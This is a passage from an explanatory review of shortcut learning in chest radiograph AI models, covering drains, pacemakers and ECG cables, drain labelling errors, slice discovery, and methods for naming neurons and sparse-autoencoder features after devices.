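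This is good evidence that the system can find an untreated pneumothorax, but weaker evidence that it is unaffected by drains. Seah and colleagues calculated the figure without drains by removing every study with a drain, including the negatives. As in the worked example, comparing patients with the same drain status hides any constant boost that a drain gives to the score. The overall AUROC would not reveal it either, because by the published counts only about 3% of the pairs behind that figure compare an untreated pneumothorax with a patient who had a drain and no pneumothorax. Even if the system had ranked those pairs at random, the overall AUROC would have fallen by only about 0.015.

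Seah and colleagues credit the detailed labels for the result. Their best argument is that posture was the only one of the four attributes they examined that was missing from the training labels, and the system's largest drop, to 0.968, was in patients who were not upright. They acknowledge that pneumothorax is also harder to see in these patients. Training the same network with and without the drain labels would test their explanation directly. The company funded the study and employed most of the researchers, though not their co-author Oakden-Rayner. The test patients came from the same population as the training patients.

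Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) found in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance of a Chest X-ray Deep Learning Model* that a later version of the system detected central lines, endotracheal tubes and feeding tubes with AUROCs above 0.99.

In 2026, Nakamura and colleagues tested another product, Fujifilm's CXR-AID, at a hospital in Tokyo. They checked its results against a CT scan taken within six hours of the radiograph. CT shows air that a radiograph can miss. They counted each side of the chest as a separate case and excluded cases in which a doctor had inserted a drain between the radiograph and the CT. The software detected 76 of 114 pneumothoraces. Drains were present in 45% of those it detected and 42% of those it missed.

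Those counts give a sensitivity of 68% with a drain and 66% without. With so few cases, the true difference could plausibly be 15 percentage points in either direction, and the comparison does not adjust for pneumothorax size. Size clearly mattered far more for detection than drains did. The median depth was 35 mm for the pneumothoraces the product detected and 13 mm for those it missed. Only two of its 19 false alarms involved devices outside the body, while ten came from folds of skin.

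### Who labels the drains, and what their mistakes do

Most of the public datasets lack drain labels, so researchers have had to make their own. A radiologist made Oakden-Rayner's labels, which cover about 1,600 NIH films. For the CheXpert test, two data science students with no experience of medical images labelled films until they had 300 pneumothoraces with a drain. They discussed their disagreements and discarded the films they still could not agree on, so the drains in the test may be unusually obvious.

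The largest set of hand-made labels is NEATX, which Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) describe in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*. Two of the researchers, neither with a medical background, studied guides to reading tubes and then labelled 3,709 NIH films with a pneumothorax and 1,011 PadChest films with a tube. Each recorded how certain they were, and the final set keeps only the films on which both were certain, including 3,543 of the NIH films.

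They compared their PadChest labels with the original ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.72 for drains and 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, which enter the windpipe through the neck. But a neural network had extracted about 90% of the original labels from reports, so its errors probably explain some of the disagreement. A comparison with Oakden-Rayner's labels was also encouraging. A drain detector trained on the non-expert labels had an AUROC of 0.92 on held-out films with non-expert labels, and 0.93 and 0.90 on two separate sets of films that Oakden-Rayner had labelled.

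NEATX covers only positives in the NIH collection, so splitting the negatives by drain requires another source of labels. Murali and colleagues searched MIMIC-CXR reports for terms such as "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube", trained a network on the resulting labels and ran it on the NIH films. They closely reproduced Oakden-Rayner's result with the labels it produced. Sourget and colleagues instead trained a network on NEATX and applied it to the negatives.

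Pedersen and colleagues reused those automatic labels, which mark 10,494 of 22,931 negatives (46%) as having a drain. That proportion seems too high, given that it was 13% among the Munich negatives, which were all supine films. The network that produced the labels was trained only on pneumothorax films, where drains are common, and this may have led it to detect too many. It also missed some drains. When Pedersen and colleagues looked closely at five images, they found drains in three that were labelled as having none, though five images are too few to estimate an error rate.

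Errors in the positives' drain labels tend to hide a gap. Suppose that a share $a$ of the "drain" group really has no drain, a share $b$ of the "no drain" group really has one, and the errors are unrelated to the model's scores within each true group. If both groups face the same negatives, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{true gap}$$

With 10% errors in each group, a true gap of 0.17 would appear as 0.136.

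Errors in the drain labels of negative films can have the opposite effect when researchers compare films with the same drain status. If the labels are right, the combined model in the worked example scores 0.75 in both groups. If half of the negatives labelled "drain" have none, its score with drains rises to 0.86. If a tenth of the negatives labelled "no drain" have one, its score without drains falls to 0.70. The gap comes from the model's real response to drains, but its size depends on the labelling errors. The exact gaps for the CLIP-based models are therefore hard to interpret.

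The pneumothorax labels can be wrong too. Cheplygina and colleagues compared the NIH disease labels with three sets of labels that experts made from the images, and found moderate agreement at best. If a report mentions a pneumothorax that the drain has already cleared, the film may still be labelled positive, and a model that responds to the drain will then be scored as correct. Cheplygina and colleagues consider non-expert labels useful for training but advise against using them to claim that one algorithm outperforms another.

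## Central lines, pacemakers, ECG leads and other diseases

Researchers have tested the chest drain far more thoroughly than any other device. The next strongest evidence is for pacemakers, which a model can learn to treat as a sign of an enlarged heart, at least when the two appear together often enough in its training data. ECG cables tend to appear on films that a model wrongly scores high for atelectasis, but nobody has shown that the cables cause the error. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether models use central lines, endotracheal tubes or feeding tubes as shortcuts.

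| Device | Disease | Evidence that models rely on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Pneumothorax | Shown by experiment |
| Pacemaker | Cardiomegaly | Shown by experiment, but only in models trained on deliberately skewed data |
| Pacemaker | Heart failure | Tested, without a clear result |
| ECG cables | Atelectasis | Suggested by correlation |
| Central line, endotracheal tube, feeding tube | Any | Assumed |

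"Shown by experiment" here means that researchers changed the device, or how often it appeared with the disease, and the model's results changed too. "Suggested by correlation" means that the model's scores correlate with the device's presence, but something else could explain this. "Assumed" means that the device is a plausible shortcut that nobody seems to have tested.

### How slice discovery works

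A subgroup test only works if someone already suspects a particular device and has labelled it. Slice discovery starts from the model's errors and looks for what the affected films have in common. (A slice is a group of films that share some characteristic.) The clustering that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried on NIH films was an early version. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, designed a newer one, which works like this:

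1. Run each film through the model and record the activations in the layer just before the disease score. Films that the model processes similarly get similar activations.
2. Compress the activations to 128 numbers. Olesen and colleagues did this with an extra layer trained on the disease labels, so that the compression would keep the information that affects the score.
3. Group the films into clusters, treating films with and without the disease separately. The errors in any one cluster then all go in the same direction.
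4. Rank the clusters by how far the scores are from the labels.
5. Look at films from the best and worst clusters and guess what distinguishes them.
6. Test the guess on labelled films.

For the ranking, they used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's score $p$ and the label $y$:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

If a cluster contains two pneumothorax films with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the squared differences are 0.01 and 0.49, and the Brier score is 0.25. AUROC can't be calculated for a cluster of only pneumothorax films, because there are no negatives to compare them with. A small cluster can also score badly by chance, so the researchers bootstrapped each cluster and picked the worst as the one whose Brier score was still high at the lower end of its bootstrap interval.

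The fifth step depends on a person noticing the right feature, which is hard if the films in a cluster have little in common. *LADDER* (2024) attributes such clusters to two earlier methods, which grouped films using a separate model trained on images and text and so lost some of what the classifier had learned. Olesen and colleagues also warn that some shortcuts may be invisible to the human eye. Even a device that is easy to see may not be the cause of the errors, because the films in a cluster also share whatever usually accompanies the device.

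### Drains and the gap between men and women

Researchers had found that chest radiograph models detected some diseases better in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. One suggested cause was that breasts cast shadows over the lungs, but a later study found that this didn't explain the gap. Olesen and colleagues tested whether chest drains could explain it. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax on NIH and CheXpert films, with one film per patient and equal numbers of men and women, and repeated the process with ten random splits of the data.

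The models gave higher scores to films with a drain in both datasets and both sexes, whether or not the film showed a pneumothorax. (In one sentence, the paper describes the pneumothorax films with the worst scores as having more drains than average, which is the opposite of what a drain shortcut would produce. Given the other results, this is probably a slip.)

In the labelled CheXpert films, about half of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, regardless of sex. Among patients without a pneumothorax, however, 23.0% of men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. By the formula from the earlier worked example, a rule that used only the drain would have an AUROC of 0.64 in men and 0.68 in women. A model that relies on drains could therefore do worse in men even if pneumothorax were equally easy to see in both sexes.

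To test this, Olesen and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each sex on two sets of CheXpert films. The difference between men and women was statistically significant in the set where drains appeared at their natural rates (p < 0.001), but not in the set where drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). The researchers concluded that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the difference.

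This is better evidence than the clusters, because the model stayed the same and only the mix of test films changed. But only 972 CheXpert films had drain labels, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Balancing the films for drains could also have balanced other differences between patients with and without them. Olesen and colleagues acknowledge that patients in the best and worst clusters also differed in their other diseases, though they think drains explain most of the gap.

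The same shortcut could favour women in one dataset and men in another. In the NIH films, 49.5% of men with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women with one. NIH patients without a pneumothorax had no drain labels, but if drains were equally common in men and women in that group, a rule based only on drains would do better in men. Training on equal numbers of men and women would not fix this in either dataset, because it doesn't change how often each sex has a drain.

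### ECG cables and atelectasis

Olesen and colleagues then used the same method on a model for atelectasis. When they looked through the best and worst clusters, they noticed that ECG cables were much more common in some than in others. They labelled 100 films from each of four clusters, although none of them was a medical expert, and found cables on these shares of the films:

| | Cluster with the smallest errors | Cluster with the largest errors |
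|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| No atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

A small error means a high score if the patient has atelectasis and a low score if not. So the clusters with cables on 99% and 95% of their films were the two with high scores, and those with cables on 50% and 10% were the two with low scores. Cables were more common in the high-scoring clusters whether or not the patients had the disease, as one would expect if the model relied on them.

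But ECG cables tend to appear on portable films of very sick patients, who often have other lines and tubes too, and the model might be responding to any of these. Comparing only portable films with and without cables would rule out some of these alternatives, and digitally erasing the cables would be a more direct test. Olesen and colleagues did neither and instead compared the extreme clusters. This is a reasonable way to find a possible shortcut, but it tends to make the link look stronger than it would be across all the films.

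They also did not test whether cables explain the performance gap between men and women for atelectasis. The abstract says that differences in how common the shortcuts are appear to cause the gap for both diseases. The introduction says only that cables "may explain" the gap for atelectasis, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

### Heart failure and skewed patient groups

Jabbour and colleagues created the correlations themselves. They used chest X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a large hospital. At least two clinicians reviewed each patient's records and X-rays to decide whether heart failure was a likely cause.

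They first trained networks to identify patient attributes from a film, with AUROCs of 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for obesity and 0.97 for having a pacemaker. In MIMIC-CXR, a network could also predict whether a patient was on Medicaid, with an AUROC of 0.70. The patient's age alone predicted this equally well, so the network may have been estimating age, perhaps from the bones. A model that appears to detect one attribute may be detecting another that accompanies it, as with the ECG cables.

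Next, they trained models to detect heart failure on groups of patients in which an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. When the attribute was sex, for example, every patient with heart failure was a woman and every other patient was a man. They compared each model with one trained on a group in which the attribute and heart failure were unrelated, and tested both on the same 111 patients, among whom heart failure was unrelated to any of the attributes.

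Skewing the training data by sex reduced the AUROC for heart failure from 0.81 to 0.66. In a similar experiment, the AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 on CheXpert. The heart failure scores of a model trained on the skewed data predicted the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.92, so the model had learned mainly to tell women from men.

Skewing the data by pacemaker made no detectable difference. The model trained on skewed data did better than the comparison model in 70% of resamples of the test patients. But only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker, too few to check how well the heart failure scores predicted pacemakers, and the skewed training group contained only about 40 patients with heart failure. The paper gives an AUROC of 0.55 (interval 0.42–0.67) for heart failure after ordinary training on this group. If the comparison model was no better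 than that, neither model had learned to recognise heart failure, and the experiment could hardly have shown a shortcut making performance worse.

Another of their experiments gives some reason to expect that a model would use pacemakers if enough patients had them. They blurred the films slightly, matching the amount of blur to the diagnosis, to create a shortcut without changing which patients were in the training set. Performance fell significantly when the difference in blur was easy or moderately easy to detect, but not when it was hard. A network could identify the easiest blur with an AUROC of 0.98, about the same as for pacemakers. The comparison is loose because blur affects the whole film, while a pacemaker covers only a small part.

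The study tested only one device, the pacemaker. Its introduction mentions ECG leads as an example of something a network might use, but the study includes no experiments with them.

### Pacemakers and enlarged hearts

Cardiomegaly is easier to study than heart failure because the public datasets have labels for it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that pacemakers in CheXpert are more common on films with cardiomegaly than on films of healthy patients. They could also use the later layers of cardiomegaly models to identify films with pacemakers, including some that the dataset had not labelled as having one. The models had therefore encoded the pacemaker, but this alone does not show that it affected their cardiomegaly scores.

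Two other papers report a link between pacemakers and cardiomegaly without testing whether a classifier relies on it. *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes the pacemaker as "closely tied" with cardiomegaly in two networks, based on looking at films. *PRISM* (2025) describes a program that edits radiographs to remove a disease. When it removed cardiomegaly, it also removed the pacemaker but left the ECG stickers and other tubes. When it removed a pleural effusion from a film that also showed cardiomegaly, the pacemaker stayed. The program, which generates images rather than diagnosing them, had evidently learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts in particular.

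In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether models use pacemakers as a shortcut for predicting cardiomegaly. They built three training sets from CheXpert, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the films with cardiomegaly showed a pacemaker. In the 50% set, pacemakers and cardiomegaly were unrelated. They trained a model on each set and measured its AUROC on films with the same proportions as its training set and on a balanced set. They then used an image generator to remove the pacemaker from test films that had one and add one to films that did not, and recorded how the cardiomegaly score changed.

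| Cardiomegaly films with a pacemaker in training | AUROC, same proportions | AUROC, balanced set | Average change after removing the pacemaker | Average change after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The model trained on the most skewed data relied heavily on the pacemaker, and without that cue it was not much better than guessing. Drains had a similar effect on pneumothorax models trained the same way on NIH films. With the 100% training set, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65. A pacemaker can therefore be about as damaging a shortcut as a drain if the correlation is equally strong.

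The image generator might have shrunk the heart while removing the pacemaker, as the *PRISM* edits suggest could happen, and a smaller heart would justify a lower score. But a smaller heart should also have lowered the 50% model's score, which did not change on average. The edits did change that model's scores on individual films, with a mean absolute change of 0.12, so a change of that size on a single film means little.

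The experiment does not establish how much a model trained on an ordinary hospital's films relies on pacemakers. That depends on how strongly pacemakers and cardiomegaly are correlated in those films, and the effect was much weaker with the 75% training set than with the 100% set. Running the same edits on a model trained on unselected CheXpert films would measure this reliance for that dataset.

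### Central lines, endotracheal tubes and feeding tubes

Most research on these devices is about finding them and checking their position. The 2020 review *Computer-Aided Assessment of Catheters and Tubes on Radiographs* describes methods for telling one type of tube from another, such as assuming that an endotracheal tube always lies between the lungs. It is hard to find published experiments on whether these devices change a model's score for a disease.

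*Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed detection study. They tested a version of Annalise CXR, the commercial system whose performance had barely dropped for pneumothorax without a drain. A radiologist and an intensive care doctor agreed on the type and position of the devices in 2,557 studies, including 477 with a central line, 262 with an endotracheal tube and 206 with a feeding tube fully in view.

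The system detected the devices almost perfectly but judged their position less accurately, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91. Its weakest results were for central lines inserted through the arm, which are thinner than the others and harder to see. The AUROC for spotting a badly placed line was 0.79 for this type and 0.87 for lines inserted through the neck. The two groups had only 23 and 32 badly placed lines, so the difference could be due to chance.

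Tang and colleagues also noticed that all ten patients whose badly placed endotracheal tubes they reviewed as misses had a second device in the esophagus, usually a feeding tube. They suggest that the second device may have interfered. But many patients on a ventilator have a feeding tube anyway. If 80% did, all ten patients would have one by chance about 11% of the time.

Models that detect tubes and lines well in other patients might also be less accurate in the sickest ones. Wongveerasin, Tongdee and Saiviroonporn (2024), in *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness*, found that models for judging the position of tubes and lines did worse on 303 films from their own hospital's intensive care unit than on a public dataset.

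None of these results show that a disease score depends on a device. A model that reports both lines and diseases calculates each score from the same activations, using a separate set of weights. Suppose one activation is 1 when a central line is present and 0 when it is not, and everything else on a film contributes −1 to the pneumonia logit. If the pneumonia score gives that activation a weight of 0, the score is 0.27 with or without the line. If the weight is 1, the line raises the score from 0.27 to 0.50. The model detects central lines equally well in both cases. Tang and colleagues reported no disease scores, so their study can't distinguish between these cases.

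Central lines, pacemakers and ECG leads are plausible shortcuts because they are signs of severe illness. However, depending on how a hospital selected its films, a central line could instead lower a model's disease score. A single "central line" label could also hide differences between a thick dialysis catheter and a faint line from the arm.

PadChest and part of the NIH collection already have the labels needed for a first test. Researchers could compare a model's pneumonia or effusion scores for patients with and without a central line. They would need to compare bedside films only with each other, and ideally match patients for how sick they were. Otherwise, a higher score in patients with a line might come from the way the film was taken or from the illness itself.

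## How neurons come to be labelled with devices

Neuron names such as "chest tube" or "central venous line" in papers usually come from software. The software takes the films on which a neuron is most active, or the reports that go with those films, and looks for words that match them, a process called concept annotation. The resulting lists include drains, central lines and pacemakers as well as diseases, but the names are often wrong or incomplete, and some combine a device with the disease it accompanies.

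### From activations to a name

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Run a large set of films through the model and record the neuron's activation on each film.
2. Keep the films with the highest activations.
3. Compare those films with a list of candidate words.
4. Give the neuron the word, or words, that match best.

The methods differ mainly in how they make the comparison. Network Dissection, from 2017, relies on masks, which are outlines that people have drawn around each object in an image. As Kim, Ahn and Kim (2024), in *Mask-Free Neuron Concept Annotation for Interpreting Neural Networks in Medical Domain*, explain, it measures how far the region where a neuron is active overlaps with each outline:

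$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in either region}}$$

Suppose a neuron is active over 200 pixels of a film, and a drain's outline covers 100 pixels, 60 of them in the active region. The intersection over union (IoU) is 60/240, or 0.25. If the outline of the pneumothorax on the same film covers 300 pixels and shares only 20 with the active region, its IoU is 20/480, or about 0.04. "Drain" is therefore the better label for the neuron, even if every film in the set shows both a drain and a pneumothorax.

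The drawback is that somebody has to make the masks by outlining every drain, catheter and patch of disease, and the method can't label a neuron with anything that nobody has outlined. A later method, TSI, applied Network Dissection to chest radiograph models and had the same limitation.

Newer methods replace the masks with a vision-language model such as MedCLIP, which can compare a film with text, so the candidate labels can be any words. But if the method compares those words with the whole film, it loses the information about where the neuron was active, which separated the drain from the pneumothorax in the example.

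### MAMMI

Kim and colleagues call their method MAMMI (Mask-free Medical Model Interpretation). They tried it on a DenseNet-121, the same design as CheXNet, that they had trained on NIH films. They took their candidate words, 1,361 nouns, from the MIMIC-CXR reports.

MAMMI keeps every film on which the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold:

$$\tau = \max(A) - (1-\alpha)\,(\max(A) - \min(A))$$

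Here $A$ is the set of the neuron's activations across all the films, and $\alpha$ is 0.93. If the activations run from 0 to 10, the threshold is 9.3. Keeping a fixed number of films for every neuron works badly for rare findings, because irrelevant films make up the number when there are too few relevant ones. With the adaptive threshold, the neurons in the second-to-last layer received 96 different names instead of 65, although the names were only slightly more accurate. A possible weakness is that a single extreme activation can raise the threshold so high that the name depends on one film.

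MedCLIP then converts the $n$ selected films and all the candidate words into lists of numbers, and each word $j$ gets a score:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o=1}^{n}\left[\cos(v_o, t_j) - \cos(v_o, t_{\text{tem}})\right]$$

Here $v_o$ is the film, $t_j$ is the word, and $t_{\text{tem}}$ is a base template, a stock phrase that names no particular finding. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. MAMMI labels the neuron with every word whose score is more than 95% of the highest.

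In this invented example, the template has a similarity of 0.40 to the films:

| Candidate word | Average similarity to the films | Score after subtracting the template |
|---|---|---|
| tube | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| pneumothorax | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| effusion | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The cut-off is 0.95 × 0.22, or 0.209, so the neuron's only name is "tube". The subtraction lowers every score equally, so it can't change which word comes first, but it makes the cut-off stricter. Without it, the cut-off would be 0.589 and "pneumothorax" would pass too. A reader who sees only the final name can't tell that "pneumothorax" came close.

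Kim and colleagues tested the names on the last layer, where the correct names are known because each neuron stands for one of the 14 NIH diseases. MAMMI's hit rate was 0.29, or 4 of the 14. It was zero when they replaced the nouns from radiology reports with general lists of 20,000 or 80,000 words. TSI also scored zero, even though its vocabulary included the names of the NIH diseases. An older method, FALCON, matched MAMMI's hit rate when Kim and colleagues gave it the MIMIC-CXR reports. Some of MAMMI's misses were probably close, because its names were on average closer in meaning to the correct ones than the other methods' names were.

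Neurons in the earlier layers have no known correct labels to check against. This matters for devices because none of the 14 NIH labels is a device, so any neuron that responds to drains must be in one of those layers.

### Names that do not fit the disease

*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) recovered some of the lost information about location. Its method covers the parts of each image where the neuron is inactive before comparing the image with the candidate words. This should stop a neuron from being named after something elsewhere in the image.

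They tried the method on a ResNet-50, another common image network, trained on chest radiographs. The candidate names were the labels of public chest X-ray datasets and short descriptions of the 14 NIH diseases that they obtained from the language model GPT-3.5. They then looked at which neurons in the network's last block had a strong influence on each disease score:

| Disease | Names of influential neurons | Do they fit? |
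|---|---|---|
| Pleural thickening | "Irregular, nodular thickening" | Yes |
| Cardiomegaly | "Enlarged heart silhouette" | Yes |
| Pneumonia | "scarring or thickening" | Partly |
| Atelectasis | "Visualization of abdominal contents in chest", "Enlarged Cardiomediastinum" | No |
| Consolidation | "abdominal contents in chest" | No |

When a name fits badly, it could be wrong, or the network could be using something unrelated to the disease. It is hard to tell which when the vocabulary is mostly disease descriptions. For example, a neuron that responded to feeding tubes might well be named "abdominal contents in chest", because the tube runs down into the abdomen and the list had few, if any, words for devices.

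Srinivas and colleagues also checked the names by generating new images from each one and counting how many strongly activated the neuron. This can expose a name that describes a feature the top images share but that does not itself activate the neuron. In the last block of a network trained on everyday photographs, 38% of the generated images reached the top 0.1% of the neuron's activations, compared with 23% for names from an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect. Checking a "chest tube" neuron this way would require a generator that can produce images of a chest tube without a pneumothorax.

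### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things would be hard to label even with a perfect naming method. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual explanation for such neurons. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular combination of activations across many neurons. The directions overlap, but they rarely interfere much because any one image involves only a few concepts.

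A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover these directions. In its basic form, it turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $h$, and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i h_i$$

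The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that each feature that remains active will represent one thing.

Abdulaal and colleagues trained a refined version, SAE-Rad, on about 240,000 MIMIC-CXR films. The network Rad-DINO summarises a radiograph in 768 numbers, which SAE-Rad expands into 49,152 features. About 14 of these are active on a typical film. To name a feature, the researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet the radiologists' reports, but not the images, for the ten films that activated it most.

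Several of the features they show respond to hardware. One responds to pacemakers, one to orthopaedic rods and screws, and one to deep brain stimulators, which are implants for Parkinson's disease. Another is captioned "right sided intra-jugular lines in the presence of sternotomy wires", meaning a central line through the neck in a patient who has had open-heart surgery. Other features respond to bowel obstruction, piercings and films with black and white reversed.

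They checked the pacemaker feature and a cardiomegaly feature by changing each feature's value and rendering the result with an image generator. Raising the pacemaker feature added a pacemaker to the image, and lowering it removed one. This is much stronger evidence for a feature's name than ten reports, but they show it for only these two features.

Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *CXR-LanIC*, applied a similar technique to a disease classifier they had trained on five findings, none of which was a device. They kept 5,000 of 1.5 million candidate features and sorted them into six categories: 1,500 pulmonary, 1,200 structural, 800 cardiac, 600 pleural, 500 artefact and 400 device. They computed the features from the text of the radiologist's report as well as the image, so a "device" feature could be active simply because the report mentions a tube. The 400 device features are therefore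 not clear evidence that the classifier learned device patterns without device labels. The researchers had not yet named the individual features, so it is unclear which devices the 400 cover.

### Devices beside diseases in MAIRA-2

The longest published list of device features comes from MAIRA-2, a model that drafts the findings section of a radiology report. Its input is a chest radiograph and, optionally, a side view, the previous film and report, and the reason for the examination. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations in MAIRA-2's middle layer.

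They named the features with GPT-4o. For each feature, it received 50 excerpts of text, half from places where the feature was strongly active and half from places where it was inactive. It saw no images, because the researchers doubted that it could interpret radiographs reliably. GPT-4o then had to predict, from the name alone, whether the feature would be active on up to 200 new excerpts. The researchers scored these predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of its "active" predictions that were right) with recall (the share of truly active excerpts that it found):

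$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

These are some of the names and their scores:

| Name of the feature | F1 |
|---|---|
| "Presence or repositioning of pigtail catheters in chest imaging" | 0.95 |
| "Descriptions of findings related to chest tube placement or removal" | 0.94 |
| "Central line or catheter placement described with specific position" | 0.92 |
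| "Focus on endotracheal tube position and monitoring devices" | 0.87 |
| "Detecting changes post chest tube removal, particularly pneumothorax assessment" | 0.86 |
| "Pacemaker presence and description in chest imaging reports" | 0.85 |
| "Presence of atelectasis in imaging findings" | 0.88 |
| "Cardiomegaly or enlarged cardiac silhouette" | 0.86 |
| "Detection of pleural effusions on imaging studies" | 0.84 |

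A pigtail catheter is a thin tube with a curled tip, often used as a chest drain. Devices and traces of surgery account for more than 30 of the 74 features in the full list. These 74 are not typical, because Bouzid and colleagues chose them mainly for their high scores. Only 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5.

The researchers treat an F1 of 0.5 as chance, which is the expected score for guessing by coin toss on a balanced set. Predicting "active" every time would score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so a score of 0.6 or 0.7 is poor support for a name. The scores in the table are well above this. Recall was consistently higher than precision in the study, which suggests that many names were too broad.

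A high F1 means that the name predicts which text activates the feature, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the feature controls what the model writes about the device. Bouzid and colleagues tested this by adding a feature's direction to MAIRA-2's activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote a report. In one example, they subtracted the pacemaker feature listed in the table, and the new report still described the pacemaker. In another, they added a feature for the position of pacemaker leads. The new report mentioned a pacemaker, but it also placed the tip of a feeding tube in the heart instead of the stomach. Of the features they added, the most successful changed the intended content and nothing else in 11% of reports. These failures could come from the names, the autoencoder or the method of changing the activations.

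*MedSAE* (2025) describes a smaller set of names for features of MedCLIP, the model that MAMMI uses to match words with films. The language model MedGemma named one feature "Diffuse bilateral pulmonary infiltrates with central line placement", which combines a sign of disease (the infiltrates) with a device. Another name mentions central venous access.

### How a device name can mislead

MAMMI can only label a neuron with a term from its vocabulary, which comes from the MIMIC-CXR reports. These reports often mention support devices, so the vocabulary almost certainly contains plenty of words for them. It is less likely to contain a good term for "a film of a very sick patient taken at the bedside". A neuron that responds to such films could therefore be labelled "tube" because that is the closest word available.

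A feature that detects a device can also be named after something else, because radiologists don't mention every device. In one of SAE-Rad's test films, the features picked up a dialysis catheter that the radiologist's report left out. A language model that reads only the reports for a feature's top ten films will misname the feature if those reports often leave out the device.

Co-occurrence is probably the most serious problem for drains. Suppose a neuron responds only to the air in a pneumothorax, and 63% of the pneumothorax films show a drain, as in the official NIH test set. If its top ten films are a random draw from these, there is an 88% chance that whoever or whatever names the neuron will see a drain in at least five of them.

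A finding can become part of a feature's label even if only five of the ten reports mention it. Abdulaal and colleagues give an example in which eight reports described an enlarged heart and five described an abnormal aorta, and Claude named the feature after both. Yet all five reports with an abnormal aorta also described an enlarged heart, so the feature might respond to the heart alone. The instructions encouraged such labels by telling Claude to join several elements with "and" if necessary. The feature for neck lines with sternotomy wires could have the same problem. Checking this would require some films with only the line and others with only the wires.

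Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tested a partial safeguard on CT and MRI scans. They measured how similar the sets of visible organs were across each feature's top ten images, and compared this with random sets of ten images. This filters out features whose top images are no more alike than random ones. It would not separate drains from pneumothorax, though, because whichever one a neuron responds to, its top films would show both more often than chance.

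A single neuron may respond to several things, such as drains, ribs and the edge of a collapsed lung. If drains activate it most strongly, its top ten films will all show drains and it will be named after them, even if most of its activity on ordinary films comes from the ribs. Also looking at films that activate it moderately would help to reveal this. Sparse autoencoders reduce the problem but do not remove it. One of the MAIRA-2 names in the table covers both the removal of a drain and the check for pneumothorax that follows, and it doesn't indicate whether the feature is associated with finding a pneumothorax or ruling one out.

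Finally, the model that supplies the names may have learned the same shortcut as the model under study. MedCLIP detects pneumothorax better when a drain is visible. If it has learned to match the word "pneumothorax" with pictures of drains, MAMMI could give that name to a neuron that responds only to drains. This mistake is worse than labelling a pneumothorax neuron "drain", because it makes the shortcut look like medical knowledge. Language models that read reports can make a similar mistake if they fill gaps with general medical knowledge. For this reason, Abdulaal and colleagues told Claude to use only the reports.

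Having a second model check the names only partly solves the problem. Wesp and colleagues showed a judge model each feature's images with five candidate names, one of them correct. For the 100 clearest features of each of two image models, the judge ranked the correct name first 70 times for one model and 83 times for the other. But the judge was another copy of the model that had written the names, so it could make the same mistakes. The wrong options were also names of randomly chosen features. A stricter test for a "chest tube" feature would include "pneumothorax" among the options. Showing the judge where the feature is active would also help. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) does this by highlighting patches of each film for an AI agent that sorts features into devices and signs of pneumothorax.

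### Why device neurons are to be expected

MAIRA-2 learned to write reports from examples by radiologists, who often describe where a tube ends or whether a drain is still in place. It could not predict these sentences well without encoding the devices. Classifiers also need to encode devices to label them well, whether they have a single "Support Devices" label or separate labels for drains and lines, as the commercial system Annalise CXR does. In all of these models, a neuron that responds to drains is an expected result of successful training.

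A model can also develop device features without any device labels. Rad-DINO learned from images alone. Devices are among the brightest and most regular objects on a chest film, so encoding them probably helps a network summarise the film. The DenseNet-121 that Kim and colleagues studied had learned from images in a similar way before they trained it on the NIH diseases.

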